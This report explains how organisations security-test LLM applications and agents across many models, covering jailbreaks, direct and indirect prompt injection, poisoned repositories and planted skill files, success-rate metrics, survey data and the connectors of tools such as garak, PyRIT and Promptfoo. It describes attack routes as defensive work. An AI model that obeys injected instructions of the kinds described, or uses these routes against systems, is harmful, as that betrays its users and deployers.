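# Security testing of LLMs across many models and applications

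## Models, applications and the compatibility problem

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what follows the text it has received. Most people use one through an application, which combines a model with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), retrieved data, tools, filters and a user interface. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending an email or editing a file. Security testers attack these systems to learn how an outsider could make them leak data, break their rules or do damage. This practice is often called "red teaming", a military term, and software now automates much of it.

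When an organisation runs several such systems, a test written for one application may not run on the next, which accepts messages in a different form, or it may run but produce a result that means something else. The compatibility problem is the difficulty of running one security test on many different targets and getting results that mean the same thing. A target is whatever system is under test, whether a bare model, an application or an agent. Most of the difficulty is in making the results comparable. A testing tool is model-agnostic if testers can use it on targets built on different models and get comparable results. It is application-agnostic if they can do the same on applications that differ in interface, purpose, data and tools.

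Tarnwick, an invented insurance company, has four LLM systems. Its customer chatbot uses a model hosted by an outside provider and exchanges messages with customers over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways. Staff search contracts and policy wordings with a document assistant that runs on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Programmers use a coding agent that reads the company's code, edits files and runs commands. The personnel department has bought an HR assistant from a supplier that does not disclose the underlying model. The security team wants to test all four systems with one tool.

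### How an LLM application is put together

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into three layers. The outermost layer, the system shell, is mostly conventional software. It includes the interface that receives requests, the code that cleans up input and output, the modules that call tools, the points where a person must approve something, and the rules for retries and timeouts. The next layer, prompt orchestration, combines the user's message, the system instructions, outside knowledge and the conversation so far into the text the model receives. The innermost layer, the inference core, comprises the model's parameters, the service that runs them, the settings for choosing each next word, and the model's safety mechanisms.

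Suppose a Tarnwick customer asks the chatbot whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The shell receives the message and checks that she has logged in. The orchestration layer then joins the system prompt, her earlier messages, two passages from the policy wording and the new question into one text. The model may receive two thousand words, most of them written by other people, although she typed only a dozen. The core generates an answer, and the shell runs it through a filter before sending it back.

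An application often changes what a tester types into the chat window before it reaches the model. According to Ma and colleagues, filtering rules, system prompts, session memory and the combining of texts often neutralise tests that work by altering a prompt, and multi-stage processing often undermines attacks designed as single, static inputs. This argument is based on how applications are built rather than on measurements, but it explains why an attack that works on a bare model can fail inside a product. An application can also be more vulnerable than the bare model, because memory and shared state can let a weakness build up over several turns, which a single-turn test would miss. Behaviour becomes less predictable, and testing more expensive, from the application's outer shell inwards to the model at its core. Ordinary unit tests still work for the shell, but the core needs statistical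 evaluation because the same input can produce different outputs.

The three-layer account does not show who controls each layer. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) divide the stack into five layers and assign each to an operator. With a hosted model, the provider runs the model, the serving machinery and the programming interface, and the developer runs only the part that assembles the context. So Tarnwick can inspect the chatbot's orchestration but nothing beneath it. It can inspect every layer of the document assistant, but only the surface of the HR assistant. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who buys through an intermediary cannot verify which model it is getting without additional mechanisms. If the supplier switches models, earlier test results no longer describe the system in use.

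### Failures of the model and failures of the application

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many vulnerabilities of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers may intend the system prompt to outrank the user, and the user to outrank a retrieved web page. Zhou and colleagues observe that nothing in current models enforces this ranking, because all three inputs arrive as tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the same sequence.

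A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a prompt that coaxes Tarnwick's chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. Prompt injection is input that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive in data that the application reads, such as an email or a web page, and NIST notes that the user is often the one harmed. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a supplier's contract so that the document assistant misleads anyone who asks about that contract.

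Other sources define prompt injection more broadly. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) summarises the 2026 list of top LLM risks from OWASP, a security foundation that defines prompt injection as any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend. This definition includes most jailbreaks. Two tools that both report a "prompt injection" score may therefore have counted different things.

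Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, a guide from the maker of an open-source testing tool, sorts threats by where they arise. Its model-layer list includes jailbreaks, hateful output, invented facts and leaks of personal data memorised in training. Its application-layer list covers threats that appear only once a developer has connected the model to other systems: indirect prompt injection, leaks of personal data from retrieved documents, unauthorised use of tools, and use of the application for unintended purposes. Leaks of personal data are on both lists, but the two kinds need different fixes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a defence against memorisation does nothing about retrieval that is too permissive. If Tarnwick's document assistant shows a salary file to the wrong employee, the fault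 lies in the document permissions, and a better-behaved model might still show the file.

The same survey notes that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore treat the whole deployment as the unit of risk. A deployment includes the model, how the software builds its context, the data and tools it can access, the authority people have delegated to it, and human oversight, so two deployments can use the same model and differ in everything else.

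How much the model matters relative to the software around it depends on the path an attack takes. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) examines an attack on coding agents in which the harness (the software around the model in an agent) automatically runs a planted command when a certain event occurs. The model plays no part after that event, so swapping it had little effect on success rates. They were identical across models in one harness, Codex CLI, and had standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points in two others. *Trojan Horse* (2026) reports a much larger effect for poisoned code repositories, where swapping the model within a fixed harness changed the success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points. The paper advises developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing an agent for its tooling.

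These findings are compatible if, as seems most likely, the poisoned repository works mainly by persuading the model and the planted command works mainly by bypassing it. Neither finding justifies ignoring the other component. In *ClawSafety* (2026), 40.0% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in one harness and 48.6% in another. The most effective route also changed. Planted skill files, which an agent loads as trusted instructions, worked best in the first harness, but malicious emails worked better in the second, at 62.5% against 50.0%. Even a system prompt can change results. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude model Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the bare API.

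### Access and success rates

In white-box testing, the tester has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In black-box testing, the tester can only send inputs and observe outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for anything in between. Of Tarnwick's systems, the document assistant certainly allows white-box work on its model, because the company holds the weights, but this work is of limited use for the other systems. According to Promptfoo, white-box methods tend to be slow and to adapt to the particular model, and it recommends black-box testing for most developers. Promptfoo sells to these developers, but its reasoning is sound. White-box methods can still matter indirectly through transfer, which is when an attack works on a model or application other than the one it was developed on. For example, an attacker can develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed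 one.

NIST separates an attacker's query access, the ability to send messages to the model, from resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will later read. Jailbreaks need only query access, while indirect prompt injection and realistic tests of it need resource control.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal. Six successes in fifty attempts give a rate of 12%. The denominator is not always the number of attempts, however. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) defines the rate as the proportion of unsafe behaviours that the tester managed to elicit. If a tester pursues ten forbidden behaviours and elicits each one on the twentieth try, the rate is 100% by behaviours but 5% by attempts (10 out of 200).

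The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced. In a constrained coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. In a system that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards). If every attempt had been an independent 17.8% chance, the rate without safeguards would have reached 1 − 0.822¹⁵, or about 95%, after fifteen attempts. The actual rate rose much more slowly, probably because attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and failed throughout in others, so the long-run rate cannot be calculated from the single-attempt rate. Later models did much better. The Decoder relays Anthropic's figures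 for Opus 5, which also differ by setting: zero successes across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

Equal success rates do not imply equal harm. A jailbreak that yields unsafe text and an agent that sends an unauthorised email each count as one success, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that the two are not equivalent.

### The three questions inside the compatibility problem

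An automated test has four parts: a connector, an attack, a scorer and a report. The connector is the code or configuration through which the tool sends input to the target and reads its reply. The attack is the input. It may come from a static suite, which is a fixed list that the tool sends unchanged to every target, or it may be adaptive, meaning the tool revises it in response to the replies. The scorer decides whether the attack succeeded, and the report collects the verdicts. *N-GLARE* (2025) describes the mainstream procedure as constructing the attack, obtaining the target's output and judging it, which leaves the connector implicit in the second step. Connecting to a single hosted model takes only a few lines of code, but connecting to Tarnwick's four systems is the first substantial task in testing them.

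The tool must first be able to exchange messages with the target. A tool that sends one web request and waits for one reply cannot use the chatbot's WebSocket unless someone writes a connector for it, and the HR assistant may require a staff login. Connection problems are tedious, but the tool returns an error, so people notice and fix them.

The attack must also fit the target, meaning it must still make sense there. Asking the document assistant for weapon-making instructions tests the model's refusals but not whether a claims handler can read the directors' contracts. An indirect injection needs a route into the application, and a connector that carries only chat messages cannot place a poisoned contract in the document store. For the coding agent, that route is the code repository, where comments, documentation and test files are both material for the task and possible carriers of instructions,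 as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note.

Even within a single agent, an attack's success depends on where it enters. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) kept the text of an attack the same and varied only its entry point in an agent built on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Moving the text from a random position to one high in the researchers' ranking raised the success rate from 25.6% to 34.7% in one set of tests and from 38.8% to 77.1% in another. If a tool puts the same injection in an arbitrary place in every application, its results therefore depend partly on whether that place happens to favour the attack.

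Detection is the remaining question: can the tool establish whether the attack worked? For an agent, the reply is poor evidence, since the harm lies in the action. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts a success only if the attacker's target string, for instance a forbidden recipient, turns up in the arguments of a real action that the agent takes through a tool. Text in which the agent merely mentions the string does not count. Over a set 𝒮 of 20 scenarios, the success rate for an injection placed in the output of the agent's *d*-th tool call is

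ASR(*d*) = (number of scenarios in 𝒮 where the target string appears in an action's arguments) / |𝒮|.

The tester has to see the tool calls to compute this. Tarnwick may be able to log them for its own agent, but it sees only on-screen text from the HR assistant. If the assistant has changed an employee's bank details, that text may not mention it.

Detecting failures also requires a definition of failure, which differs between applications. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes work that shifts evaluation from universal harms towards the operating rules of the particular application. For example, if Tarnwick's chatbot promises a payout that the policy excludes, that is a failure for the company, but no general list of harmful content would include it.

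A tool can solve connection completely without addressing fit or detection. Suppose Tarnwick buys one with working connectors for all four systems. It sends each system the same 500 jailbreaks, searches the replies for phrases of refusal, and reports a percentage for each. The percentages look comparable, but for the coding agent, the test never involved the repository or checked the commands the agent ran. Coverage, the share of the relevant ways of attacking a target that a test exercises, is close to zero for the agent, yet its score may well be the best of the four.

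This kind of product is common enough that OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* warns buyers about superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test the behaviour of a real system or only run a packaged set of prompts. Part of the reason is that a tool gives no error message when its attacks don't fit the target. When an attack that could never have harmed the target fails, the tool records a pass. Poor fit therefore mostly makes systems look safer than they are, whereas bad scoring can also make them look less safe.

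### Counting integrations

A shared interface can reduce the number of integrations needed to connect testing tools to systems. If an organisation has *T* testing tools and *S* systems and writes a separate integration for each pair, it needs *T* × *S* integrations. If each tool and each system implements a shared interface once, it needs *T* + *S*. For five tools and 40 systems, that is 45 integrations instead of 200. The gap widens as the organisation adds systems, because a forty-first system needs five more integrations without the shared interface and only one more with it.

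The saving depends on having several tools and several systems. *T* × *S* exceeds *T* + *S* exactly when (*T* − 1)(*S* − 1) is greater than 1. With one tool and 40 systems, a shared interface would increase the number of integrations from 40 to 41. Tarnwick, with four systems and perhaps two tools, would go from eight integrations to six, which might not justify the effort of agreeing on an interface. The count also treats every integration as equal work, although the bought-in HR assistant could easily take longer to integrate than the other three systems together.

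The information a shared interface carries matters as much as the number of connections it saves. An interface that passes only text in and text out achieves the 45 but does not support detection for any agent. Ma and colleagues propose a richer interface, the Agent Interaction Communication Language, in which programs exchange typed messages (a query, a plan, a result, an error) labelled with the model version and with identifiers that let a tester replay a run. Tool calls would appear as pairs of queries and results that a scorer could read directly. The language is still a proposal, and it helps only where an application's developers adopt it. Tarnwick, for example, cannot rewrite its supplier's HR assistant to use it.

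No shared interface reduces the work of fitting tests to each system. Someone still has to work out what an attacker would want from each of the 40 systems and how hostile text could get in, and that work grows with *S*.

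## Surveys, usage data and guidance: what enterprises run and are asked to test

Tarnwick is invented, but its mixture of systems is ordinary. The best evidence is telemetry, the records that software collects as it runs, because it shows what companies use rather than what they remember or intend. Two vendors publish telemetry from their own customers. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses data from the monitoring software it sells, and Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data from its cloud security platform. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed people who build agents. Gifts from Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies supported their work. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a poll of executives for a16z, an investment firm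 that holds a stake in OpenAI. Dataiku, a software vendor, ran another executive poll with the pollster Harris.

| Source | Sample | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | Over 1,000 customers, to March 2026 | Organisations using three or more models | Over 70% |
| Orca Security | Over 1,200 customers, second quarter of 2026 | AI cloud users with four or more types of AI service | 55.3% |
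| Pan and colleagues | 22 deployed agents, 2025 | Agents that use more than one model | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives at very large companies | Companies with three or more model families in testing or production | 81% |
| Dataiku | 600 chief information officers | Those who expect to rely on two or more providers in 2026 | 81% |

The two figures of 81% are not comparable, since one describes current use and the other an expectation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were not a random sample and may over-represent companies that are advanced in AI. Datadog also acknowledges that its customers lean towards cloud platforms. In *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures*, Knowles (2026) gives Datadog's figure as 69%, a trivial difference. The 59% from Pan and colleagues has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, because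 only 22 respondents answered that question. Still, Datadog and a16z both find that most companies use at least three models or model families, despite having different samples and commercial interests.

### Variety in models and in the software around them

Connecting a testing tool to five models from one provider is much easier than connecting it to five providers. In Orca Security's 2024 data, 79% of organisations used GPT-3.5. By 2026 the most common model, GPT-4o, reached only 37.6%. The shares of the seven most common text-generating models add up to about 190%, so the average organisation in that count ran 1.9 of the seven. Orca concludes that a five-model market means five API shapes and five safety profiles, but its data support the safety profiles better than the API shapes. The ten most common models all came from OpenAI and ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where one connector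 could probably reach most of them, although each could still respond differently to the same attack.

Orca's method misses most use of Anthropic's Claude, which companies usually access through other routes, so the actual mix of providers is wider than its data shows. Orca estimates that the average company building with AI uses two providers. In Datadog's data, OpenAI's share fell from 75% to 63% in a year, while Google Gemini and Claude gained 20 and 23 points.

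The software around the models varies too. An agent framework is a library that manages an agent's state, its tool calls and the order of its steps. Orca found one at 56.2% of AI adopters, and Datadog found one at almost 18% of organisations, up from about 9% a year earlier. The figures probably differ because Orca counted companies already using AI, whereas Datadog searched the dependencies of the services it monitors. Neither figure shows that a company's important agents run on a framework. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 61% used one, but 17 of the 20 teams they interviewed had written their own code instead. These teams needed to connect to proprietary systems, found the basic agent loop easy to write, or worked under policies that banned certain outside libraries.

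A tester could observe an agent's tool calls by plugging into LangGraph, the most popular framework, but Orca found LangGraph at only about a quarter of AI adopters, and custom code has no standard place to plug in. Planted documents can also reach a model by different routes, because companies that use retrieval run an average of 3.78 vector databases, which let software search text by meaning. Datadog estimates that system prompts make up 69% of the text its customers send to models, so two applications on the same model may share little of their input.

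Telemetry also undercounts applications that companies buy from others. HackerOne (2026), which sells security testing, surveyed just over 300 security leaders at companies with revenue of at least $250 million. Stephens reports in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t* that 78% of those surveyed had agents in production, 72% had coding assistants and 66% had AI embedded in software they rent. Wang and colleagues also found a shift towards third-party applications for most uses. Most of these products are probably as opaque to a security team as Tarnwick's HR assistant.

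### When the model changes and the application does not

Companies add models faster than they remove them. In Datadog's data, 17% of organisations were using Claude Sonnet 4.6 within a month of its release in early 2026. In March, 19% still used its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, and 22% used the much older GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that companies often keep older OpenAI models because they work well enough. Pan and colleagues report that teams also keep old models because they have fitted their prompts, code and evaluations to one model's behaviour, and a newer model can break them. One team had to run old models alongside new ones.

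A provider can end this arrangement by retiring the old model. When Datadog found GPT-4o to be the most common model in its customers' request records, OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT, and Datadog called the future of its API support "somewhat uncertain". Once a provider switches off a hosted model, the company has to move the application to another, even if the application's code hasn't changed. The old test results then cover a combination of model and application that is no longer in use. The replacement may refuse different requests, give the system prompt more or less weight, or call tools in different circumstances. The poisoned-repository experiments described earlier show that such a swap can change the attack success rate considerably. A company that holds a model's weights can choose when to switch.

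Suppose a company has 40 applications, each built on one hosted model, and each model is retired after a year. The company has 40 retests to run a year, even if it changes nothing itself. If each application uses three models that retire at different times, it has 120. Testing each new model once, on its own, would take far less work but would miss the effects of 40 different sets of prompts, data and tools. A shared testing tool therefore saves effort every time a model is retired, while the work it saves on integrations is mostly saved once.

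Less visible components also change, including embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. OpenAI released better and cheaper successors to its text-embedding-ada-002 in January 2024, but Orca Security still found the old model at 29.1% of organisations two years later, because replacing it means reprocessing every stored document. When a company does replace it, the search returns different passages, so a planted document that the old search never found could start reaching the LLM.

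### How many companies test

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) has the widest sample, with 804 respondents from 92 countries according to AB magazine. The share of respondents who said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 2026 figure comprises 40% whose organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations did so only once. A "process" might be a questionnaire for the supplier to fill in, so the share of organisations that attack their own applications to test them is probably well below 64%.

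Official British figures are much lower. Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of UK businesses between August and December 2025 for DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). It found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of this group had security practices for managing its risks, or about 7% of all businesses (0.31 × 0.24). Much of the difference must come from the sample, which includes very small firms and firms only considering AI. The question also covers any practice for managing AI risk, so it doesn't measure testing either.

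HackerOne's survey is more relevant to large companies with many applications, although HackerOne sells security testing. Of its respondents, 94% ran more AI or machine-learning systems than a year earlier, and 66% formally tested at least 61% of their systems. HackerOne calls the 28-point difference between these figures an "AI Security Gap", but subtracting them makes little sense because a company can add systems and test nearly all of them. The 66% figure does show that even among large companies whose security leaders work on AI, about a third leave a substantial part of their systems without formal tests.

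There is less evidence on retesting after a model change. The nearest figure is the Forum's 40%, but a company that reviews its tools every January may not notice that a provider replaced a model in March. Stephens recommends using automated attacks as regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work, whenever models, prompts or tools change, but it is unclear how many companies do this.

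The interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest that many teams would have few tests to rerun. Fifteen of the 20 teams worked without a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. These methods mostly check quality, which the teams said they put ahead of security. For security, they relied on restrictions such as read-only access. Five teams had built benchmarks, but the tasks were too specific to reuse easily elsewhere. One voice-agent team gave each client its own tools and localised dialogue, which made a standard benchmark unworkable.

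HackerOne also reports that organisations testing at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an AI-related incident, and it presents this as proof that coverage reduces the likelihood of one. A survey taken at one time can't establish that, because companies that test nearly everything may also have bigger security budgets or fewer exposed systems. The survey could also understate the benefit of testing, because it counts vulnerabilities as incidents and companies find those by testing. None of these figures compares a common testing tool with separate tests for each application. They show that companies have varied systems to test, but testers would need to run both approaches on the same targets to find out whether a common tool catches more flaws.

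### What the guidance asks testers to do

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (20 October 2026) divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers models, applications, agents and multimodal interfaces, which handle images or sound as well as text. A tool that sends attacks and scores the replies mainly helps with exploitation and supplies material for the report. A company that buys one such tool for all its systems still has to do most of the eight phases for each system, because both the ways hostile text could enter and the impact of an attack depend on the particular application and what it can reach.

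OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of its AI Exchange, gives more detailed instructions. For agents, it distinguishes four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure (including credentials and logs), and communication between agents. Testers should decide in advance how much of each layer they need to cover, then state which layers they tested, to what depth and with how many attacks. They should also list the threats they did not test, because OWASP counts gaps in coverage as findings. If Tarnwick had followed this rule, the report on its coding agent would have shown, alongside the good jailbreak score, that nobody had tested the agent's tools.

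OWASP wants testers to attack the system that users will use. They should send inputs through the application's own interface, so that its filters apply, and use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. Because outputs vary, they should run each test several times and report a rate. They should repeat the tests regularly, and at least before each deployment. Each result applies only to the configuration tested, so it is out of date once the model changes.

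For anything beyond a generic chatbot, OWASP also expects testers to tailor the attacks and the scoring. For example, a car dealer's chatbot may be required not to quote prices, which a general attack library is unlikely to cover. Each attack should, where possible, come with its own method of detection. In another example, an attacker hides instructions in a support ticket. The test checks whether the application calls the tool that retrieves passwords and then sends data outside the company, and depends little on how the reply is worded.

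For applications that retrieve documents, OWASP splits the test into two steps. Testers first load a document containing the attack through the normal route and confirm that a search can find it. They then check whether the model follows its instructions. If a single score combined the two steps, an attack that never reached the model would look like one that the model resisted. Testing this way may require a special interface that carries hostile text along the same path as outside data, and someone has to build it for each application.

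Older security standards require much less. In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis that presents its own testing tool, Jannawar (2026) argues that SOC 2, a widely used audit standard, has no control for prompt injection, and that SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, has no baseline for adversarial text. If so, a company can satisfy its auditors on both without running attacks against any of its LLM applications. The EU's AI Act applies more directly to applications, because its high-risk category depends on how a system is used. Orca lists employment screening and credit decisions among the uses that companies should check. Companies can therefore have different legal duties for two applications built on the same model, and a test report on the model alone would not show whether either one complies.

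Some of the tests OWASP recommends don't involve the model. Testers send forged tool calls directly to the component that decides whether to allow them. They also search the document index with different users' credentials to check whether it returns passages those users aren't allowed to read. A company needs to repeat these tests when its own tools, permissions or data change, but not when a provider retires a model. Testers must write separate tests for each application, based on its tools and access rules.

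## Tool designs: connecting one tester to many systems

To run any test, a tool needs a connector that can put the attack into a request the application accepts, log in, keep track of the conversation, and find the answer in the response. Toolmakers publish documentation for their connectors, and often the source code. This material is good evidence of what a connection requires and where it can go wrong, but poor evidence of the effort involved, because manuals omit things like time spent waiting for a test account.

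### Provider interfaces and the OpenAI format

The simplest connectors each serve one provider. The tester enters a key and a model name, and the connector handles the rest. For example, garak, an open-source scanner for LLM weaknesses, has a connector for NVIDIA's cloud functions that sends the prompt to one address and then polls another until the reply is ready.

Palo Alto Networks' *Connection Methods*, part of the manual for the security company's commercial testing tool, lists separate connectors for Amazon Bedrock, Databricks, Microsoft Copilot Studio and several other platforms. Each has its own login setup. For a Copilot Studio agent, for example, the customer must register an application with Microsoft's identity service and consent to its permissions. The connectors for Hugging Face, Databricks and Copilot Studio carry only text, so a tester can't use them to send an attack hidden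 in an image, even if the target accepts images.

Many providers and toolmakers avoid some of this work by copying OpenAI's request format. A request contains a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. The answer is at a fixed place in the response. A connector built for this format can therefore reach any server that accepts it, whatever model the server runs. The OpenAI chat connector in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, also works with other companies' compatible models. garak uses a small extension of its OpenAI-compatible connector to reach the server version of NeMo Guardrails, software that puts filters around a model. According to Lakera's *Agent Overview*, which documents Check Point's testing tool, an agent that needs the full conversation with every request should follow this format.

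Models that accept the same request format can still behave differently. The older setting for maximum reply length in PyRIT's connector does not work with OpenAI's own o1 models. Testers must also tell the tool whether a compatible model can return structured data, because some attacks rely on it. These differences tend to cause visible errors, but differences in default reply length can distort a comparison without anyone noticing. PyRIT's connector for Hugging Face models that run locally stops after 20 tokens by default, and its connector for Azure Machine Learning stops after 400. The default in garak's NeMo connector is 150. At about three quarters of a word per token, the two PyRIT defaults limit one model to about 15 words and another to about 300. A harmful answer may well begin with 15 harmless words, so testers comparing models have to set the same limit for all of them.

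A provider connector usually reaches the model and bypasses the application. Tarnwick could test its chatbot's hosted model this way within minutes, but the test would omit the system prompt, the retrieved policy wording and the output filter. The sample request in Palo Alto Networks' *REST API or Streaming or WebSocket Connection Method* includes a system prompt that the tester writes, and the company suggests setting up several targets that differ only in this prompt. This works well for comparing prompts, but the results apply to the live application only as far as the tester has reproduced it. Promptfoo's sample configuration for Chatbase, a service for building chatbots, also sets the model and a temperature of zero (the setting that makes replies least random) in the request, so the tester is attacking a different system if the live chatbot uses other settings.

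### Templates, captured requests and web pages

Most applications have their own request format, and a generic connector lets the tester describe it. In garak's connector for REST interfaces (ordinary web requests), the tester supplies an address and a request template, in which $INPUT marks where the attack goes and $KEY stands for the password or key. The tester also names the response field that contains the answer. Suppose Tarnwick's document assistant accepts a "question" and returns an "answer" and a list of "sources". A dozen lines of configuration will connect it, and the tool will keep the answer and discard the sources. By default, the connector waits 20 seconds for a reply, and it retries when the server reports too many requests. A tester who needs more than a template can extend the connector in Python.

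The version in Palo Alto Networks' tool uses the markers {INPUT} and {RESPONSE}, and it can fill in the template from a cURL command, a one-line web request that developers often already have. Promptfoo's *HTTP/HTTPS API* describes a more flexible connector that can also sign requests cryptographically. Testers can add short pieces of JavaScript to reshape the request or extract the answer or a session identifier from the response, so configuring the connector can be close to programming.

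Templates require someone to know the application's request format. For a web application without a documented interface, PyRIT offers HTTPTarget, which replays a captured request. The tester chats with the application in a browser while a program such as Burp records the traffic. The tester then finds the request that carried the chat message and replaces the message with the marker {PROMPT}, which shows the tool where to insert each attack. A small function extracts the answer from the response. This approach is quick and reaches the application through the same route as a user's browser. But the captured request usually contains cookies from the tester's session, which will expire. If the tester forgets to insert the marker, the tool presumably sends the original harmless message every time.

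PyRIT's PlaywrightTarget operates the web page through Playwright, a library for automating browsers. The tester writes a function that types the attack into the chat box, presses the send button, waits and reads what appears. PlaywrightTarget handles only text and images. It may be Tarnwick's best route into the HR assistant, which has a staff login and no interface that the company controls. It will be slower than sending requests, and it may break whenever the supplier redesigns the page. If it fails, PyRIT can print its attacks for a person to paste in, then import the scores from a spreadsheet file.

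A WebSocket application may send an answer in dozens of pieces, mixed with notices that the other side is typing, so the connector has to work out which messages belong to the answer and when it has ended. By default, garak's WebSocket connector allows 20 seconds for a response and caps the answer at 10,000 characters. It also discards any message that contains the word "typing", including one that is part of the answer.

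Promptfoo's *WebSockets* has the tester write a function that receives each message and returns the text so far and whether the answer is complete. The connector waits up to five minutes, but it opens a new connection for each call, so every turn of a multi-turn attack starts a new conversation if the application ties its memory to the connection instead of to a session identifier. The built-in WebSocket connector in Palo Alto Networks' tool doesn't support sessions or multi-turn attacks, and it can't recognise the target's own error messages for filtered replies.

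### Custom code

When a template can't describe the target, someone has to write a program. Palo Alto Networks' *Custom Target Adapters* gives an unusually specific list of the cases in which this happens:

- The target has an unusual message format, needs several calls for one answer, or requires signed requests.
- Every request must contain a fresh value, such as a timestamp or a random identifier.
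- The tool must open a session before the conversation starts and carry its identifier from turn to turn.
- Logging in takes several steps or uses a non-standard exchange of tokens (here, temporary digital passes).
- The target communicates through something other than ordinary web requests, such as GraphQL (a query language for web services), an unusual use of WebSocket, or the supplier's own software library.

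Testers do not need custom code for a different web address or header, or for a standard OAuth login, in which the tool exchanges stored credentials for a temporary token. The list of cases that do need custom code comes from a vendor that sells a solution for them, but the other tools' documentation supports it. The connectors above handle most of the listed cases only through code that the tester writes.

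An adapter is a Python script with up to five functions. For an ordinary web application, one function builds the request, the platform sends it, and another function reads the reply. For any other system, a single function, call_target, builds the request, sends it and reads the reply. Two optional functions log in and open a session.

The customer enters the script and its passwords in the platform's web interface. The platform sends them through an encrypted connection to the customer's own infrastructure. There the script runs in a sidecar, a small container that the customer deploys together with a program linking its network to the testing service. The script's author can write a draft without this software, but the customer must approve and install the software before anyone can validate or activate the adapter. That time varies by customer, and the manual gives no estimate.

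Palo Alto Networks' *Adapter SDK Reference* sets limits on each call. The script must finish within 110 seconds, and a web request through the platform's own client can take up to 100 of those. The script can carry up to 64 KB of login data and another 64 KB of session data between turns. A reply can be up to 10 MB, which is about three minutes of uncompressed speech. The script can use only the standard library and a few other Python packages, so testing a target that works only through its supplier's library may have to wait until Palo Alto Networks adds that library.

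A limit of 110 seconds is plenty for a chatbot, but a coding agent may work on one task for half an hour, and the turn fails if the adapter waits for it to finish. Tarnwick could test its coding agent with short tasks, or return an early progress message as the reply, but the attack might not take effect until later. garak's default of 20 seconds would exclude even more agents, although testers can raise it. Such time limits bias coverage towards short tasks, which give an agent fewer opportunities to read hostile text.

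An adapter can be reused if its author leaves out addresses, account names and keys, and sets them separately for each target. If 30 of a company's 40 applications sit behind one internal gateway with one message format, a single adapter can connect all 30. The number of adapters a company needs depends on how many different interfaces it has, which may be far fewer than its applications. Tarnwick gains little from this because its four systems have nothing in common, though it can use the same adapter for the test and live versions of each.

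Sometimes the target has to change to fit the tester. Palo Alto Networks' *n8n and AI Red Teaming Integration* tells customers how to connect an agent from n8n, a service for building automated workflows. They put a web entry point at the start of the workflow and, for multi-turn attacks, add a memory component that uses the tester's session identifier. If the live workflow starts when an email arrives, the modified version skips the email step, which is where an outside attacker would most likely get in.

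### Connecting Tarnwick's chatbot

Suppose Tarnwick's chatbot issues a login token that lasts an hour, requires a new session for each conversation, and streams its answers over a WebSocket. The built-in connector can't maintain the session, so the security team writes an adapter.

| Function | When it runs | Use for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| authenticate | When the platform needs a new login | Exchanges an account name and secret for a token |
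| session_pre_process | On the first turn of each conversation | Opens a session and returns its identifier |
| pre_process | Every turn, before the request | None, because the chatbot doesn't answer ordinary web requests |
| post_process | Every turn, after the response | None, for the same reason |
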